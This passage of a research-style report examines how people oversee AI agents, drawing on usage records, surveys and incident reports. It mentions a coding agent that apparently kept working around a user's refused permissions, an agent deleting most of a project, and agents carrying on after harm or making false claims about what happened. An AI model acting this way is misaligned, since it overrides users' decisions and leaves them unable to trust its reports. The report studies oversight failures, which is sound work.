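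The programming language Python counts from zero, while the language MATLAB counts from one. An agent that moves data between them without correcting for this shifts every label by one video frame, so each label belongs to the wrong moment. The error isn't visible in the plot, where the two lines still alternate, and the code still runs.

The bed manager could have a similar check. On each ward, occupied, free and closed beds should add up to the number on the register, and a display of all three would make it obvious that the closures were missing. Like Ryo's plot, it would miss smaller errors, such as a bed that reopened yesterday. Someone who knows hospitals would also have to think of it, since a developer who has never worked on a ward may not know which numbers should add up.

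Steering, the third kind, means setting the agent's limits and instructions before it starts. The team argued about how much to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, giving the agent credit for a method the scientists had supplied. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run.

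Outside a test, there is no harm in including the solution in the request, so the bed manager should write "count only open beds" if she thinks of it. But if she has to specify everything a competent colleague would know, she might as well do the count herself. The hospital could save her some of this work by storing its definitions once for all users.

Passi and Singh didn't measure how often the scientists caught errors, and they studied only one laboratory, which can't represent other workplaces. The scientists ran prepared tests and studied the results afterwards instead of watching agents continuously, so Ryo's plot is an example of what someone monitoring agents could look for, but it isn't evidence that people can sustain that attention. The scientists were also experts who had time to investigate because finding the agents' failures was their job, which isn't true of a manager in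 the middle of a shift.

### Do professionals lose skills they stop using?

Some field evidence now supports Bainbridge's warning that operators lose skills they no longer practise, though it doesn't involve language models. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and co-authors reported on four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced software for spotting polyps during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

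A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the study can't establish that the software caused it, because it compared two periods and had no group of centres that never used the software. The patients and the doctors' workload may have differed between the periods. Doctors who had come to expect the software might also have searched less carefully on days without it, a change in habit that they could reverse more quickly than a loss of skill.

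The AI Consult study suggests the opposite. The share of visits in which the tool's first comment in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the comments, and stayed at 45–50% among those who couldn't. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned from the alerts and began to avoid the mistakes beforehand. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes in a way that drew fewer red comments from GPT-4o. The study ran for only 11 weeks, and nobody tested how these clinicians performed after the tool was taken away.

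One possible reason for the difference is when the AI gives its advice. AI Consult comments after the clinician has written something, so the clinician still practises making the decision. Polyp software marks the screen while the doctor is searching. A bed agent that delivers a finished forecast leaves the manager with even less to practise than polyp software does. No study has directly compared advice given during the work with advice given after it, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

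A hospital could test this by having some managers, on randomly chosen days, make their own forecast before seeing the agent's, then comparing their accuracy over a year with that of managers who always see the agent's forecast first. To measure skill and not just habit, both groups would also need occasional days without the agent, announced in advance so that nobody relies on it for warnings.

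## Usage records and interviews from deployed agents

Companies that run agents already have records of what their users approve, refuse and interrupt, and this evidence is easier to collect than data from a year-long hospital trial. The records cover people doing their own work, with their own files at risk. But the largest published sets come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Anthropic decides what to count and publish.

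### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run every action without asking in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it, typically about 45 seconds.)

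Both rates can rise because users can stop a bad step either by refusing it or by interrupting the agent. Those who approve each step seldom need to interrupt because they can refuse, while those who let the agent run have no prompt to refuse and have to interrupt instead. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving steps to monitoring, which isn't necessarily a loss of oversight.

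That move may not explain the whole rise. Suppose the chance of an interruption depended only on whether automatic approval was on, with a rate of a when it was off and b when it was on. Then

0.8a + 0.2b = 5%

0.6a + 0.4b = 9%

which gives a = 1% and b = 21%. People would have to interrupt about 20 times as often with automatic approval as without it. That is possible, but Anthropic also suggests that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

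The heaviest users may also have been different from the start. The curves include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

Not every interruption is a correction. In a sample of 500,000, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% holds for experienced users, they interrupt to add context or correct the agent in about 3% of turns. Claude itself classified the reasons, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying sessions.

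### What users approve, reject and switch off

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. If the two figures are comparable, the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3% in five months. Users may have become less attentive, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad actions.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic sees this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That is plausible, since users see a plan before the work starts, while they can get hundreds of permission prompts a day. But the 39% doesn't show that users reject the right plans, and some rejections may only be requests for a small change. In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants distrusted correct plans about as often as faulty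 ones.

Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that allow some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules allow any code run in a programming language such as Python, and so permit almost any action.

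The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that people still see. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions that would normally need approval, and 600 of them run under such rules or in bypass mode. The user sees prompts for the other 400 and refuses 12, which is 3% of the prompts but 1.2% of the actions.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and under automated review. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and only from accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

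At that severity level or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with automated review. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what else the safety systems flag. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 sessions in each mode cause serious unrequested harm, and the systems flag all 10. If they flag 159 manual sessions and 417 automated ones in total, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the rate of harm is the same. Automated sessions could well attract more harmless flags if they run longer. The bias could also run the other way, which would make automated review safer than it looks. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it compared, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

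Users also chose their own mode, and those who switched on automated review may have kept better backups or given the agent different work. The manual group may include many actions that nobody looked at, because users' own rules approved them automatically. If so, the comparison is with manual approval as people practise it, which is useful but provides little evidence about the judgement of someone who reads the prompt.

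Grading errors could also distort the gap. If the model wrongly marked 2% of harmless sessions as seriously harmful in both groups, the true shares would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, a wider gap in relative terms. If its mistakes depended on the mode, they could create a gap where none exists. The result agrees with Anthropic's test on 1,053 paid testers, but measuring how much harm automated review prevents in real use would require assigning the mode at random.

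### Automated review becomes the default

Automated review became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026 (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, newer versions use automated review by default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on all plans.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the same default would reach most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The documentation covers only Claude Code, so it doesn't confirm that the change reached the other apps. The extension matters for decision support because many people use those apps for work other than programming. However, the published figures on approvals and harm come only from Claude Code.

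The new default also changes how later records can be interpreted. Before August, most users had to turn off the prompts themselves, so a rise in automatic approval could reflect growing trust. Someone who uses automated review now may never have thought about the setting, and the approval rate for manual prompts will increasingly be based on people who chose to keep them.

### What practitioners say they do

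Salerno and colleagues asked people directly about their reasons, which click records don't include. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers.

| Behaviour | Claude Code records | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answering prompts | 97% of prompts approved | 48% read requests carefully, 34% skim them, 21% approve by default |
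| Stepping in | 5% to 9% of turns interrupted | 69% interrupt, redirect or stop the agent |
| Leaving the agent alone | 25% of sessions start with prompts bypassed | 40% let it run with little active monitoring |

The two columns can be reconciled because the records count prompts, turns and sessions, while the survey counts people. If a user interrupts 9% of turns and each turn is independent, the chance of at least one interruption in 20 turns is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%. Most users can therefore truthfully say that they interrupt the agent, even though they let most of its turns run.

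A third of respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and the true share is probably higher because people tend to overstate how careful they are. One interviewee stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another said they had three hours to deliver something and decided not to read any of it. That person's approval record would look the same as one from someone who had read every line.

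About 77% of respondents look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% look more closely at unexpected requests. A request to read the bed register is neither, so the bed manager would have little reason to check it closely, even though this is the step where her agent goes wrong.

Records of refusals can mislead too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and he felt it had found a way around his refusals. A count of refusals would still include his as successful interventions.

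The survey recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, so they may have stronger views on permissions than most users. About 58% wanted a lasting log of what the agent had done, though 42% said they sometimes skip its reasoning or stop reading partway. A log can still help someone find out later what went wrong, even if nobody reads it during the work.

### How people check charts

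The closest evidence to the bed manager's situation comes from *Vibe Analysis* (Spivak, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews from September and October 2025 with 18 people who make data visualisations with language models. Most participants said they did not fully trust the models, and they described the following checks.

| Check | Participants who mentioned it | Would it reveal the closed beds? |
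|---|---|---|
| Look for visible errors | 8 | Only if 20 usable beds in orthopaedics looks wrong |
| Compare a few data points with the source | 5 | Only if one is a closed bed and the manager recognises it |
| Check figures such as the minimum and maximum | 5 | No: they match the register |
| Run the code | 4 | No: it runs and returns 72 |
| Compare with the raw data | 3 | No: the raw data includes the closed beds |
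| Read the code | 2 | Yes, to someone who knows where the hospital records closures |
| Consult a trusted outside source | 2 | Yes, if the source lists closures |

If the manager picked five of the 72 beds at random, she would have about a 31% chance of including at least one of the five closed beds. She would still have to remember that it was closed, because the register doesn't show closures.

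These counts come from 18 participants, so they don't measure how common each check is, and people may not have mentioned everything they do. The interviews suggest why reading the code is rare. Some tools show only the finished chart, and some participants couldn't have checked the code because they didn't program. One participant who did use code described results that look fine but group the data wrongly or rely on a default he wouldn't have chosen.

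Users who check one change can also miss another. A participant asked a model to shade certain American states on a map, and it left one out. When she asked for the missing state, the model shaded it along with the whole Eastern seaboard. Its next attempt removed the seaboard and added the Canadian provinces. She could see these mistakes at a glance, but an unwanted change to a filter might leave the chart looking normal.

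### Reports of damaged files

Public reports show what happens when checks fail, but not how often they fail. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 158 were incidents with confirmed harm, 49 were demonstrated attacks, and 83 were weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. User review contributed to 105 of the 290.

Users had let actions run without approval in 80 of the reports, or 28%. This is close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with approval prompts bypassed. Comparing the two figures can't establish whether bypassing prompts adds risk, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and nobody knows how many sessions without prompts ended safely.

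A sensible exception to a safeguard can stay in force after it is no longer needed. In one report, a user of Cursor, another coding agent, switched off its deletion protection so that it could remove duplicate files, and Cursor later deleted 90% of the project. If the bed manager let her agent send messages freely during one busy weekend, that permission should expire on Monday.

In the cases where the researchers could tell, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately. The share is probably lower for agents' mistakes in general, because people can only report damage that somebody has noticed. Missing files are also easy to notice, whereas if an agent's mistake caused an unexpected bed shortage, staff might blame a busy Saturday. The agent's account would be little help in finding the cause. In 68% of cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and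 in 11% it made false claims about what had happened.

### What a decision-support product should record

A record that the manager approved four transfers doesn't show whether she considered them. The time she took is weak evidence, because she might decide in three seconds if she knows the wards, or leave the prompt open during a phone call. A record that she opened the bed count before approving is better evidence, though it doesn't prove that she understood the figure. To check her understanding, the interface could follow a small random share of approvals with a question about which beds the count included. If these questions were frequent, she would just click through them.

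Someone has to judge separately whether refusals were right by reviewing a sample of decisions, as with clinicians' overrides. The number of patients and open beds on Saturday would show how accurate the forecast was, whether or not she approved the transfers. But if she refused a transfer, those numbers wouldn't show how the patient would have fared in the other hospital.

Users' behaviour in coding may also be a poor guide to their behaviour in decision support. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent activity that Anthropic sampled from its business customers and other developers, while business intelligence made up no more than a few percent. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare it before release. A programmer can often test a change within minutes, but the bed manager may not discover a mistake until patients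 arrive. Where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it, users may move from approval to monitoring more slowly or in a different way.

Only records from decision-support products can fill that gap, and they would need more than a count of clicks.

| Event | What to record | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives an answer or proposes an action | The original version, its stated assumptions and the data as it stood | Did the user correct an error or introduce one? |
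| A prompt appears | Its exact text, the evidence available, what the user opened and how many prompts came before | Could the user have made a considered decision? |
| The user decides | Approval, edit, refusal of one action or refusal of the approach, with an optional reason | What did the refusal mean? |
| An action runs without a prompt | The rule, default or automated reviewer that allowed it, and who chose that setting | How much did no person review? |
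| The user interrupts or takes over | The step under way and what changed afterwards | Was it a correction? |
| The agent continues after a refusal | Its next tool calls, linked to the refusal | Did it get around the user's decision? |
| The outcome becomes known | The actual figures, and an expert's verdict on a random sample of approvals and refusals | What are the catch rate and the false refusal rate? |

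Zhong and colleagues' file system already keeps part of such a record. When it controls access to a file, it records whether the agent tried to read or write, and whether the software blocked the access or the user allowed or denied it. Keeping those results separate prevents the software's blocks from being counted as evidence of human vigilance. A hospital would also need to know what the manager saw when she decided.

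The record would be even more useful if the hospital randomly assigned each day's low-risk actions to either the manager or an automated reviewer. It could then compare how many wrong actions each approved and how many correct ones each refused, without the self-selection that weakens Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions.
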